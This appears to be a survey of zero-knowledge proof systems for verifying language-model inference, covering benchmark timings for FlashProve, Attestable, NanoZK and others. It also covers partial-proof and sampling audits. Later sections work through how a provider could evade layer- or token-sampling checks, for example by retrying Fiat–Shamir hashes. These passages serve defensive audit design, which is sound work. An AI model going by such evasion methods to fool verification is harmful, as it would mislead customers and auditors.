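*NanoZK*, posted on the ICLR 2026 conference site, contains both measurements and a projection. According to noze, proving the multi-layer part of a small transformer block took 6.3 seconds, or about 43 including setup. Proving attention took 0.9 seconds when 16 numbers represented each token (a width of 16) and 184 seconds at a width of 256. The researchers measured complete blocks only up to a width of 128.

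Their figure of about 68 seconds per block at width 768, the width of GPT-2, is a projection that assumes a GPU. The measured attention times grow roughly with the square of the width, so attention alone would take about 1,600 seconds at width 768 on the original hardware. The projection therefore requires a GPU to be more than 20 times faster, which is plausible but untested.

Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) also break a model into small operations in *OpenLLM*, an August preprint that had not been peer reviewed when it came out. They design a non-interactive proof for each non-linear function and combine these into proofs of whole models. They report tests of single operators, end-to-end inference and larger models, and say that the system outperforms earlier end-to-end ones, but the abstract gives no timings to support that. The design may well be good, but how it compares with other systems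 depends on how large the "larger models" were.

### The report of a 400-billion-parameter proof

VerInf would be the most important entry in this history if its details were better documented. According to Infobae, Anthropic gives a figure of 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, or about 51 seconds per token.

If this was a complete proof, proofs had already passed the supposed limit of 13 billion parameters before November 2026, and FlashProve's advance was in speed, not model size. The newspaper's short account doesn't settle this because it omits the date and hardware of the VerInf run, and whether the proof covered every layer or hid the weights. The figure also comes from the developers of a faster competitor. It may still be right, but it would be unwise to use it to decide who was first.

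*Maverick* (2026) is a September 2026 protocol for private and verifiable inference that delegates matrix-vector multiplication to another party. It is unrelated to VerInf's result, although it shares its name with a Llama 4 model listed in its bibliography.

### The timings side by side

The table brings together the main figures. A dash marks a number that the abstract, announcement or press report behind the row doesn't give.

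| System and date | Model and parameters | What the timing covers | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Peer review and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML, 2024 | GPT-2, 117 million | One inference | 64-thread server | 3,601 s | – | 19 s | EuroSys 2024; public code |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | One forward pass | GPU | Under 15 min | Under 200 kB | – | CCS 2024; public code |
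| zkPyTorch, March 2025 | Llama 3, 8 billion | One token, setup not described | One processor core | 150 s | – | – | Preprint; developer kit offered |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | One inference | – | Under 25 s | – | – | USENIX Security 2025; outside researchers have run it |
| ZKTorch, 2025 | GPT-J, 6 billion | Two tokens | 64-thread server | 1,397.5 s | 6.54 MB | 62.6 s | Preprint; public code |
| ZKTorch, 2025 | Llama 2, 7 billion | One token | 64-thread server | 2,645.5 s | 22.85 MB | 100.1 s | Preprint; public code |
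| ZK-DeepSeek, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | One matrix product, 24 tokens | Desktop computer | 204,138 s | 32–36 kB | 0.3 s | Preprint; public code |
| DeepProve, 2025–26 | GPT-2 | Whole replies | – | 174 tokens/min | – | 1–3.7 s | CCS 2026; public code |
| DeepProve, 2025–26 | Gemma 3 | Whole replies | – | 86 tokens/min | – | 1–3.7 s | CCS 2026; public code |
| NanoZK, 2026 | Small test block | Multi-layer part of one block | – | 6.3 s, or 43 s with setup | – | 0.02 s | On ICLR 2026 site |
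| VerInf, date not reported | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,000 tokens, coverage not reported | – | 14.3 h | – | – | Known from Anthropic's account |

Ranking the proving times would be misleading, partly because they cover different amounts of text. zkLLM's 15 minutes is for a complete forward pass, which can process many tokens at once. That would be less than half a second per token if the pass covered 2,000 tokens, but 900 seconds per token, six times zkPyTorch's 150, if it covered only one.

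Single-token tests make a prover look slower per token than it would on longer inputs. ZKTorch's 44 minutes for one token of Llama 2 includes all the work that depends on the weights but not the text. A second token would probably add much less than 44 minutes, but Chen and colleagues give no timing for a longer Llama 2 input.

This may also explain part of the large gap between ZKTorch and zkPyTorch. ZKTorch took 2,645.5 seconds with 64 threads available, or about 169,000 thread-seconds, to prove one token of a 7-billion-parameter model. Polyhedra claims that zkPyTorch needs 150 seconds on one core for a token of an 8-billion-parameter model, which is about 1,100 times less. Some of ZKTorch's threads were probably idle for much of the run, and the two systems use different kinds of proof. Polyhedra may also have averaged its time over a long passage. Without a description of the experiment,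 readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from a better prover.

DeepProve's advantage over zkGPT also depends on how proving time per token is counted. Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve is 20 to 60 times as fast as earlier systems. At 174 tokens a minute, it takes about 0.34 seconds per token of GPT-2. If zkGPT needs a separate proof of nearly 25 seconds for each token of a reply, DeepProve is about 70 times as fast. But Sanjaya and colleagues' single zkGPT proof for 64 tokens took only 2.3 seconds per token, which makes DeepProve about 7 times as fast. Their version in 12 groups of layers took 0.48 seconds per token, not far from DeepProve's rate. These runs used different machines, so none of the ratios fairly compares the two designs.

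Even results from one system can look inconsistent. Besides the 3,601 seconds for ZKML on GPT-2, Chen and colleagues report 159 seconds per token for the same system and model. The two figures would agree if the longer run covered about 23 tokens, but Chen and colleagues don't say how many it covered.

A model's parameter count is also a poor guide to how hard its inference is to prove. In the ZKTorch experiments, the slowest model by far was 3D-UNet, which processes three-dimensional medical scans and has only 19 million parameters. Its proof took 568,543 seconds (more than six days), 215 times as long as the proof for one token of Llama 2, which has several hundred times as many parameters. A three-dimensional scan contains about two million points, and the network applies its weights repeatedly across them. For language models, the equivalent of a large scan is a long context. A proof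 of one token with a large model is therefore weak evidence that the same proof system could handle a long conversation, even with a much smaller model.

ZK-DeepSeek has by far the slowest prover for the amount of computation it covers, but its proofs are tiny and quick to check. An auditor who needs to store millions of proofs might accept slower proving in exchange for smaller proofs, but a customer waiting for a proof in the middle of a conversation would not.

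### Attestable's August 2026 claim

Attestable's numbers are far better than any in the table, but outsiders can't check them. Several former executives of StarkWare, an Israeli company known for zero-knowledge proofs on blockchains, founded Attestable in July 2025 with Shahar Papini, a former engineer at the AI company Safe Superintelligence. Globes reported in February 2026 that Attestable had raised nearly $20 million at a $71 million valuation, before it had a product.

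In its launch announcement on 11 August 2026, Attestable said people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible, and claimed, "We solved it." A comparison by noze shows that the company was more cautious in its technical post, where it called the benchmarks "alpha results" and limited the context to 16,000 tokens, one sixteenth of what the tested model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, can normally handle.

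On one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, Attestable reports proving 53 tokens a second for a single sequence of 16,000 tokens and 77 for four sequences of 4,000 tokens proved together. The proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB in size and take 157 to 648 milliseconds to check. The post doesn't give total proving times, but at these rates they would be about five minutes for the long sequence and three and a half for the four shorter ones.

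Speeds of this order are credible. Solberg's Sable, which has been described in detail, proves four 4,096-token sequences of a 32-billion-parameter model together at about 65 tokens a second on one GPU. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and even for one such sequence they are at least 17 times the size of Attestable's. Sable is therefore much better evidence for the claimed speed than for the claim to combine that speed with small proofs and secret weights.

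The post is also inconsistent about the arithmetic. One passage says that the system proves all non-linear operations in floating point but converts every matrix multiplication to integers. Another gives the conversion of these multiplications to 8-bit integers as the only limitation, and a third says that inference uses floating point for almost all operations. Matrix multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in a language model, so "almost all" can be true only if it counts types of operation, not calculations. If the non-linear steps do run in floating point, Attestable has solved part of the problem that Sable and FlashProve avoid by using integers throughout. But converting the matrix multiplications to integers can still change which token comes next.

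The lack of a security analysis is a more serious problem. Attestable claims 100 bits of security, which means a forger would need around 2<sup>100</sup> steps, and says that its proofs would withstand attacks by quantum computers. At launch it did not name the proof system, the finite field or the parameters that determine how likely a false proof is to pass. A prover can run faster by making fewer random checks, so outsiders can't properly judge its speed until they know how many it makes.

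noze found nothing on 12 August that would let anyone outside the company repeat the benchmarks. In its November article about FlashProve, Infobae repeated the range of 53 to 77 tokens a second and said that Attestable had still not published its code.

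## A proof for a 400-billion-parameter model, and what is still undemonstrated

Unlike Attestable's system, FlashProve comes with code that outsiders can read and run. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers at MIT, StarkWare and EPFL. Help Net Security reports that the repository contains the prover, two verifiers, a protocol specification and machine-checked security proofs. The researchers call the system intermediate progress and say it isn't ready for production, according to Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026).

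### How FlashProve builds a proof

According to Solberg, FlashProve is built from interactive oracle proofs, in which the prover's messages are long lists of numbers and the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen entries of each. The prover commits to each list by hashing it, and the Fiat–Shamir method determines which entries it must reveal.

The provider encodes the weights with a Reed–Solomon code, mixes in random numbers to hide them, and publishes a commitment to the result. For each batch of requests, it runs the integer model and commits to the intermediate values in a similar way. Random challenges reduce the model's equations to a few equations about combinations of the committed values. The provider reveals enough entries to show that these equations hold.

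A Reed–Solomon code treats a block of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at more points than there were numbers. For example, the pair 3 and 5 becomes 3 + 5X, which has the values 3, 8, 13 and 18 at the points 0 to 3. If a cheating provider changes the 5 to a 6, the list becomes 3, 9, 15 and 21. Three of the four entries change, because two different lines meet at most once. For the same reason, changing one weight in a block of eight million would alter more than half of a list twice that long. Checking a few random entries is therefore enough to expose the change, whereas checking a few random weights would almost certainly miss it.

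To commit to the list, the prover hashes its entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To reveal one entry out of 16 million, the prover sends the entry and 24 hashes, which the verifier uses to recompute the final hash.

A cheating prover could also hash a list that doesn't come from any polynomial of the right degree. Proximity tests prevent this. The best-known one, FRI, repeatedly folds the polynomial in half. Take

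$$f(X)=3+5X+2X^2+7X^3=(3+2X^2)+X\,(5+7X^2).$$

If the challenge is 10, the prover adds ten times the second bracket to the first and writes *Y* for *X*<sup>2</sup>, which gives 53 + 72*Y*. The verifier can check the fold at *X* = 1 from two entries of the old list, f(1) = 17 and f(−1) = −7. Half their sum is 5 and half their difference is 12. The folded value should therefore be 5 + 10 · 12 = 125, which matches 53 + 72*Y* at *Y* = 1. Twenty-four folds reduce a polynomial with 16 million coefficients to a single number. FlashProve's proximity tests are zero-knowledge, so the entries they reveal don't disclose the weights.

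Relying on hashes also makes proving faster, because a hash function accepts numbers of any size and the prover can avoid the very large field that zkLLM needs. FlashProve uses the Goldilocks field, whose prime is 2<sup>64</sup> − 2<sup>32</sup> + 1, so each number fits in one machine word. Arithmetic in this field is slower than in Sable's 31-bit field, but there is far more room before a sum wraps around. Unlike KZG, hash-based commitments don't require a group of people to carry out a secret setup.

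The choice of field can explain only part of FlashProve's lead over earlier systems. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* reports that Anthropic credits the improvements to its model Claude, which found new ways to apply tools from the cryptographic literature. Ticong describes a narrower contribution, in which Claude helped optimise the verification software. Two other sources of efficiency are easier to examine. FlashProve proves requests in batches, and the model it works on uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token.

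### Streaming the weights through one GPU

The weights of Llama 4 Maverick take up about 200 GB at 4 bits each, but the H100 used in the tests holds only 80 GB. FlashProve therefore keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and passes them through the GPU in layer-sized segments. Help Net Security puts the memory needed at about 290 GB, and Solberg puts it at about 260 GB.

Batching makes this practical. A batch contains 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each, or 24,576 tokens in all. Different tokens use different experts, so a batch of this size probably needs nearly all of the weights, but each segment is used for every request while it is on the card. If the connection carries 50 GB a second, moving all the weights once takes 4 seconds, or about 2% of the 223 seconds needed to prove a batch, though the prover probably needs more than one pass. The same transfer would take up a much larger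 share of the time for a request proved alone.

According to Infobae, FlashProve supports only mixture-of-experts models. These take much less work to prove, since each token uses only some of the parameters, about 16 billion of 400 billion in Maverick's case. If proving time rose in proportion to the active parameters, a dense 400-billion-parameter model would take about 92 minutes per batch, and proving would slow from 110 tokens a second to between 4 and 5.

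But the mathematics does not rule out dense models. Solberg calculates a proving time of 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per token per active parameter for FlashProve, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on the dense model Qwen2.5-32B. The restriction therefore looks like a choice about which models the code supports.

FlashProve handles sparse models unusually well. Sable takes 6 to 11 times as long per active parameter and token on Qwen3-30B-A3B as FlashProve takes on Maverick. Part of the difference arises because Qwen3-30B-A3B has only 3.3 billion active parameters over which to spread the work of computing attention and committing to all the weights. FlashProve also ran on much shorter texts.

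### Checking the benchmark figures

| Quantity | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Proving time for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 223 s on one H100 with 24 processor cores |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB per request |
| Time to check a proof | 17 s on 24 processor threads, 21 s on one |
| Time to commit to the weights | 2,324 s, or about 39 minutes |
| Commitment download | 6.5 MB |
| Use of one commitment | at most 688,127 batches |
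| GPU time relative to prefill in vLLM | 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

These figures come from Anthropic's own tests, as reported by Solberg and Help Net Security, and they are consistent with each other. Dividing 24,576 tokens by 223 seconds gives the advertised 110 tokens a second, and 688,127 full batches contain about 16.5 million requests.

The speed is an average over a batch. Each request accounts for about 9.3 seconds of GPU time, but a customer whose request is in a full batch waits nearly four minutes for the proof, plus the time the batch takes to fill. This is acceptable for an audit but awkward for an application that checks an answer before acting on it.

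Running the verifier on 24 processor threads instead of one saves only four seconds, so most of the checking must run in sequence. Customers with ordinary computers therefore lose little time. Delivering the proofs is harder, because a provider that attached one to each of a million replies would send out nearly 19 terabytes.

The researchers measured the overhead by comparing FlashProve with vLLM running the same model in 8-bit floating point on eight H100s. A ratio of 72 means each of those GPUs processed about 7,900 prompt tokens a second. To prove text as fast as that server could process it, a provider would need 576 H100s, or about 750 at the heaviest load.

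### Why the weight commitment expires

Each proof reveals some entries of the encoded weights, and the random numbers mixed into a commitment can mask only a limited number of them. Suppose a provider hides the weight 5 by drawing the line 5 + 3X, where the slope 3 is random, and reveals only points on the line. An observer who sees the value 8 at X = 1 learns nothing about the weight, because a weight of 6 and a slope of 2 would give the same value. But if the observer also sees the value 11 at X = 2, only one line fits, and the observer can calculate that the weight is 5. A second random coefficient would make it safe to reveal two points, and a third would make it safe to reveal three. The provider has to set this limit when it makes the commitment.

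Solberg gives FlashProve's allowance as 688,127 batches. A half-empty batch presumably uses as much of the allowance as a full one, so the total of 16 million requests assumes that every batch is full. One GPU running continuously would take almost five years to reach the limit, but a thousand would reach it in less than two days.

Making a new commitment takes 39 minutes, which is negligible by comparison. It is harder to persuade customers that the new commitment contains the same weights as the old one. The random numbers also prevent outsiders from recomputing a FlashProve commitment from a downloaded model, which they can do with a Sable commitment. To allow this, the provider would have to disclose the random numbers, which would be harmless for an open-weight model but would defeat their purpose for a closed one.

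*FlashProve-Next* describes a commitment that doesn't run out. Its prover opens the encoded weights inside the zero-knowledge proof, so the entries never become public.

### What the Lean proofs guarantee

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer checks. Anthropic's researchers used it to prove FlashProve's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. A machine-checked proof is stronger evidence than a proof on paper, because people easily miss errors in long cryptographic arguments.

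But the theorem applies only to the model its definitions describe. If the Lean description of attention left out the rule that a position can't use information from later ones, Lean would still accept the proof, even though it described the wrong model. Help Net Security reports that the researchers don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. A person has to compare them, and the repository includes an interactive visualiser to help.

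The Lean verifier is slow, so most users would run the C++ version, which has no formal guarantee. The two agreed on every test proof, which makes an ordinary bug less likely, but a forger would look for a malformed proof that nobody had tested. Solberg tests Sable's verifier more aggressively, by corrupting each message in a small model's proof in turn and confirming that the verifier rejects each version. Even this covers only the kinds of forgery that the tester thinks of. For a high-stakes decision, an auditor could run the Lean verifier despite the delay.

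None of the prover has been formally verified, but this is less serious for soundness because a correct verifier rejects false proofs however faulty the prover is. The secrecy of the weights, however, does depend on the prover. If a bug caused it to hide the weights 5 and 9 with the same random number, subtracting one hidden value from the other would reveal that the weights differ by 4. The customer's verifier would not detect the bug, because both proofs would be valid.

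The theorems also don't fully cover the configuration in the benchmarks. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the Lean proofs establish soundness and zero knowledge for single requests, but zero knowledge for batches isn't yet formalised. FlashProve gets much of its efficiency from proving 24 requests together, and these may belong to different customers. A flaw in the batching could reveal information about the weights or about another customer's prompt. The batched version may well be secure, but calling it "verified" overstates the current evidence.

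The theorems also don't cover timing. Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that proving time could leak information about the weights, a risk that this version doesn't address. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, proving time might depend on how evenly the gating network spreads tokens among the experts. A customer who sent many chosen prompts and timed the proofs could then learn something about the gating weights. A provider could prevent this by releasing every proof at a fixed deadline, though the deadline would have to allow for the slowest batch.

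### What a frontier-scale demonstration requires

To show that proofs work for the most capable models in service, a system would have to handle both their large parameter counts and the conditions in which providers run them.

| Requirement | FlashProve's result |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of billions of parameters | Passes |
| The arithmetic and sampling used in service | Fails |
| The context lengths used in service | Fails |
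| Every token of the reply | Partly passes |
| Affordable cost | Passes for spot checks, fails for every reply |
| A closed model in service | Not attempted |
| Independent reproduction | Open |

Maverick has 400.7 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the largest model in zkLLM's tests. Providers keep the sizes of their closed models secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the largest are two or ten times bigger than Maverick. A larger mixture-of-experts model would need more main memory to hold its weights, but the proving work depends more on how many parameters are active. A model with 100 billion active parameters would be a much harder test than Maverick, even with the same total.

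FlashProve does not cover floating-point arithmetic or random sampling. Anthropic's researchers scored 192 stored replies, and none matched the top choices of FlashProve's integer model throughout.

*FlashProve-Next* deals with both problems, but so far only on small models. One of its tests used Qwen3-0.6B, with a hidden system prompt, a 15-token question, 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 10-token answer. The full set of 315 random checks took 3,878 seconds, about 1,009 times as long as generating the reply. A later version took 570 seconds for a reply that took 5.5 seconds to generate, but it ran on a larger GPU, used fewer checks and allowed a higher risk of error. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the researcher proved only 64 blocks of matrix multiplication, with the weights in those blocks made public. Native floating-point inference with secret weights has therefore not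 been demonstrated on a model near Maverick's size.

**Context length.** The 1,024-token limit, which includes the system prompt, is about 800 English words. Many commercial system prompts would exceed it on their own. In another *FlashProve-Next* test, a 20-turn session with an AI agent reached 18,506 tokens, about 18 times the limit.

The benchmark's short window also hardly tests attention, which grows faster than the rest of the work as the context lengthens. By the formula fitted earlier to Sable's lookup counts, attention would account for only about 7% of the lookups at 1,024 tokens. Sable has handled 16,384 tokens, but with a 32-billion-parameter model and without hiding the weights. No published proof combines a model of Maverick's size with a context that long.

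The main benchmark checks one token per request. Checking every token is no slower, but it relies on FlashProve's looser policy, and Solberg points out that a reply cut short passes as a complete one. For example, if a model answers a question about two medicines with "They are safe to combine, except in patients with kidney disease," a provider could stop after "combine" and still obtain a valid proof.

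Proving a million 1,024-token requests a day would take about 108 H100s running continuously, while vLLM could process the same text as prompts on one or two. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per GPU, the proofs would cost about $7,700 a day, or less than a cent each. Some customers would pay that for a medical or legal answer. For routine chat, it would multiply the provider's costs, which is why ENTER.CO regards FlashProve as a laboratory tool. Proving one request in a thousand would cost about $8 a day, provided the chosen requests fit within 1,024 tokens.

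Real-time proofs, which would reach the customer together with the reply, are harder to achieve. In a talk summarised in *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen, one of ZKTorch's developers, said that work over the previous two years had made them increasingly plausible for frontier models in the coming years. FlashProve supports that view, but a full batch would have to finish many times faster for proofs to arrive that soon.

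FlashProve has not yet been demonstrated on a closed model in service. Anthropic tested it on a model that anyone can download, so there were no secret weights to protect. A closed model would give attackers a reason to look for leaks through timing or programming errors. The provider would also have to reveal the architecture, which FlashProve doesn't hide.

*FlashProve-Next* cites a result, Hollow-LLM, which shows that a valid proof for a large public architecture doesn't guarantee customers a large amount of useful computation. A provider could set most of the weights in a nominally 400-billion-parameter model to zero and commit to those weights. People can rule this out for Maverick by inspecting its weights, but they can't inspect the weights of a closed model.

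Such a test doesn't seem close. Ticong notes that the repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artifact and that Anthropic has announced no integration with its commercial Claude services. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it.

Many university groups could try to reproduce the result independently, since the code is open source, the Maverick weights can be downloaded, and the prover needs only one H100 with enough main memory. But Solberg and *FlashProve-Next* both quote Anthropic's performance figures without reporting a rerun of the benchmark. The figures are plausible because Sable's speed per active parameter on dense models is similar. A useful reproduction would measure the proving time again and also try to get forged proofs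 past the C++ verifier, since a fast prover is of little value if the verifier most customers use accepts forgeries.

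## Proofs that cover only part of a computation

FlashProve's main benchmark is a partial proof because it covers every layer of the model but only one token of each reply. A full proof takes tens of times as much GPU time as processing the text, and a provider can reduce that time by proving less. The provider can leave out layers, token positions or whole requests. It can also prove only a small model that works alongside the main one, such as a safety classifier, or only a single test run and none of its daily traffic. A partial proof can be as sound as a full one for the claim it supports, but that claim is narrower than "this model wrote this reply", and sometimes much narrower than it appears.

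### Selected layers

Write *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> for the table of row values that leaves layer ℓ, *f*<sub>ℓ</sub> for that layer's computation and *W*<sub>ℓ</sub> for its weights. The provider publishes a commitment *B*<sub>ℓ</sub> to each table. A proof for a set *S* of layers then establishes that there are weights *W* and tables *h* such that

$$\mathrm{Open}(C,W)=1\quad\text{and, for every }\ell\in S,\quad \mathrm{Open}(B_{\ell-1},h_{\ell-1})=\mathrm{Open}(B_\ell,h_\ell)=1,\quad h_\ell=f_\ell(W_\ell,h_{\ell-1}).$$

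The proof shows that each layer in *S* turned its committed input into its committed output using the committed weights. It does not constrain what the layers outside *S* computed.

*NanoZK* produces a separate proof for each layer and, like ZKTorch and zkComposer, links neighbouring proofs through a shared commitment. A chain of hashes fixes the order of the commitments. Each hash covers the previous hash, the next commitment and the layer's number. The verifier computes this chain itself, so the prover doesn't have to prove the hashes. Each commitment also contains a random number that hides the row values.

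*NanoZK* puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 3 × 10<sup>−37</sup> for a 32-layer model if the verifier checks every layer, along with the steps that read in the prompt and score the next token. It acknowledges that full soundness requires checking every layer, and that the verifier will not detect tampering confined to layers it skips.

A toy model with four layers shows how such tampering works. The layers double a number, add 3, multiply by 5 and subtract 1, so an input of 1 becomes 2, then 5, 25 and 24. Suppose the provider proves layers 1, 2 and 4. After layer 3 it commits to 40 instead of 25, and layer 4 correctly turns 40 into 39. All three proofs are valid and the chain of commitments is intact, but the answer is wrong. The provider could not have produced a valid proof of layer 3, because 5 · 5 is not 40.

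If even one layer of 48 is left unproven, the proofs of the layers before it no longer constrain the output. If the gap is at the last layer, the provider can commit to almost any final row, including one that makes "safe" the top-scoring next token when the model would have chosen "dangerous", and then give a valid proof of the scoring step. A provider that only wants to save money gains much less, since skipping one layer saves about 2% of the computation.

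The largest complete block that *NanoZK* proved had a width of 128 and took 94.2 seconds on an ordinary processor. At a width of 256, the combined circuit needed more than the machine's 64 GB of memory. The projected times for GPT-2 (about 14 minutes for 12 layers in sequence, or 2 minutes on 12 GPUs) assume a GPU speeds up the main cryptographic operation 15 to 30 times. In the paper's appendix, an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, was at most 8.1 times as fast as a single processor thread and about twice as fast as 32 threads. A data-centre GPU would be faster, but the paper reports no measurements on one.

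The proving times for the feed-forward part of a block are also puzzling, because they rise only from 4.8 to 6.5 seconds between a width of 64 and a width of 2,048, while the number of multiplications grows about a thousandfold. The paper says the size of the circuit hardly depends on the width, but a circuit of a given size can hold only a limited number of multiplications. Outsiders can't confirm that each layer proof covers the whole layer until they can inspect the code, which the paper says will be released.

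The verifier took 41 seconds to check 12 layers at widths up to 256, and the projected time at GPT-2's width is about 6 minutes, or 30 seconds with 12 threads. An ordinary processor can run GPT-2 itself on a short text in a fraction of a second. However, an auditor can store the layer proofs and recheck any one of them later.

### Selected token positions

For a reply of *G* tokens, the full statement requires every token to follow from the prompt and the tokens before it. A proof for a set *P* of positions keeps only some of these conditions:

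$$y_t = D\big(F(W,\; x \,\Vert\, y_{<t}),\; r,\; t\big)\quad\text{for every } t\in P .$$

The earlier tokens *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> appear on the right-hand side as input. If a token's position isn't in *P*, the proof takes that token as given and doesn't establish how it was produced.

Suppose a customer asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. An employee of the provider types "Yes, they are safe to take together" and runs the committed model to get the next token, which is a full stop. The provider can then prove that the model produced the full stop. The proof covers all the model's layers and every word of the text, but it shows only that the model processed the answer, not that the model wrote it.

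Who picks the position matters a great deal. A good language model predicts many words of human writing correctly, such as "America" after "the United States of", so a provider that picks the position itself can find a provable one in almost any text. The verifier can prevent this by picking positions at random after receiving the reply, but the chance of catching a cheating provider then depends on how many positions are wrong. Suppose a smaller model wrote a 200-token reply that differs from the committed model's output at 20 positions. Checking 20 random positions has about an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. If the provider instead changed a single "No" to "Yes" and let the committed model continue from there, only one position is wrong, and the same check has a 10% chance of finding it.

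Proving only some of a reply's tokens saves little computation, because the prover still has to process all the earlier tokens. The practical benefit is that a provider serving in floating point can usually use an integer model to prove any one token of its reply, but rarely the whole reply.

### A random sample of requests

A provider can also prove some requests in full and others not at all. For a sample *R*, the statement is that one set of weights opens the commitment and satisfies

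$$f(W,x_i)=y_i\quad\text{for every } i\in R .$$

This doesn't establish anything about the requests outside *R*, and the reason to trust those is statistical. If the auditor picks each request with probability *q*, a provider that cheats on *n* of them escapes with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When one request in a thousand is proved, a provider that cheats on 3,000 requests has a 95% chance of being caught. A service that sent 100,000 of its million daily requests to a smaller model would almost certainly be caught the same day. But a provider that altered a single reply would escape 99.9% of the time, so sampling is good evidence about a service's general conduct but very weak evidence about any particular answer.

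Sampling works for layers as well, and *NanoZK* gives the formula for repeated audits. Suppose a model has 48 layers, the provider tampers with one of them on every request, and the auditor demands a proof of one random layer each time. Each request then exposes the cheat with probability 1/48, and 100 requests expose it with probability

$$1-\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{100}\approx 0.88 .$$

The result depends heavily on how the provider cheats.

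| Provider's conduct, with one random layer of 48 checked | Detection per request | Detection within 100 requests | Requests needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips 12 layers on every request | 25% | Almost certain | 17 |
| Alters one layer on every request | 2.1% | 88% | 219 |
| Alters one layer on a random 1% of requests | 0.02% | 2.1% | About 22,100 |
| Alters one layer on a single request | 2.1% on that request, 0 on others | At most 2.1% | Never reaches 99% |

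For a 48-layer model, checking one random layer of every request takes as many layer proofs as checking all the layers of one random request in 48, but it can detect cheating more often. If the provider alters one layer per request, both plans have the same chance of detecting it. If the provider skips 12 layers per request, the first plan has a 25% chance of detecting it on each request, compared with 2.1% for the second. The first plan requires the provider to commit to its intermediate tables on every request, so it saves money only if those commitments take little computation.

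These probabilities depend on the provider committing to all its tables before it learns which layer it has to prove. A provider that knew the auditor would ask for layer 5 could tamper with layer 17 undetected. The probabilities also depend on the auditor choosing at random each time, independently of earlier choices, and treating a missing proof as a failure. If missing proofs were excused, the provider could blame a crashed server whenever the auditor chose layer 17.

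*NanoZK* suggests deriving the choice of layers from a hash of the commitments, by the Fiat–Shamir method. This would make the audit non-interactive, but it would also let the provider avoid detection. Suppose the provider has altered layer 17 and the hash selects that layer. The provider can change the random number in one commitment, hash again, and get a new selection within a fraction of a second. It would rarely need more than two tries, so the 88% in the example would fall to almost zero. Full proofs can withstand such retries because each retry succeeds with a probability of around 2<sup>−100</sup>, whereas here it succeeds 47 times out of 48. The choice has to come from a source the provider doesn't control, such as the auditor or a public source of randomness, after the commitments are fixed.

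An auditor who can check only some of a model's layers may prefer those that affect the output most. *NanoZK* ranks layers by Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in the weights. In GPT-2, the top-ranked half of the layers accounted for 64.7% of the total sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for a random half. Across three models, the average gain over random selection was 9.6 percentage points. The ranking helps find accidental faults, but a cheating provider has the weights and can compute it too. The order is also fairly stable across different kinds of text, so the provider could predict which layers the auditor will skip. *NanoZK* includes a safer option, which draws layers at random with higher odds for the sensitive ones.

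When the challenge arrives, the provider must also be able to produce the tables it committed to. For the 1,199-position request on Qwen2.5-32B, the 64 tables between layers hold about 393 million numbers, or roughly 0.4 GB even at one byte each. A provider serving an integer model can delete the tables and recompute them. A provider serving a floating-point model may get slightly different numbers the second time, and would then fail to open its own commitments even if it were honest.

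### Random paths through the record of a run

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* goes further by sampling individual numbers. The provider commits to the weights in advance. For each request, it runs the model, commits to the whole execution trace (every value the network computes, arranged in a Merkle tree), and sends the reply. The verifier then sends a random challenge that determines a path through the network.

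The path starts at a random output value. The provider opens that value, all the values that feed into it and the weights between them, and the verifier checks that

$$a_j=\phi\Big(\sum_{i} w_{ij}\,a_i\Big),$$

where *a<sub>j</sub>* is the value being checked, the sum runs over the values that feed into it, and φ is the activation function. The verifier next picks one of those values at random and checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input. The researchers first considered checking a single random value anywhere in the trace. This worked poorly because differences between models showed up mainly in late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. A path always includes the output, which the customer cares about, and ends at the input, which the provider can't change.

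A small network shows how a cheating provider could still pass. The inputs are 1 and 2. The first hidden value is their sum, 3, and the second is twice the first input plus the second input, 4. The output is the sum of the hidden values, 7. To report 9 instead, a provider records the second hidden value as 6. The output check passes because 3 + 6 is 9. The check also passes if the path continues to the first hidden value, but if it continues to the second, the verifier finds 6 where 4 should be. The chance of detection is therefore one half, and in a layer of *N* values it would be 1/*N*.

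For this reason the paper distinguishes between kinds of cheating. In the mildest, the provider runs another model and commits honestly to that model's trace. The paper calls protection against this "other-model soundness". It proves that the chance of missing such a substitution is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{sep}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tst}},$$

where ε<sub>sep</sub> is the chance that two models give clearly different outputs but similar traces, and ε<sub>tst</sub> is the chance that the test misses a difference between traces that is really there. Both have to be estimated by experiment, so the guarantee is statistical. Full soundness, against a provider that may invent any output and any trace, remains an open problem for language models.

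The researchers tested the idea on two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. One was trained to tell dogs from cats, the other to tell dogs from squirrels. On 3,522 pictures of dogs, with 50 random paths for each, the two models' internal values differed by an average of at least 0.070 along every path. Their early layers were nearly identical.

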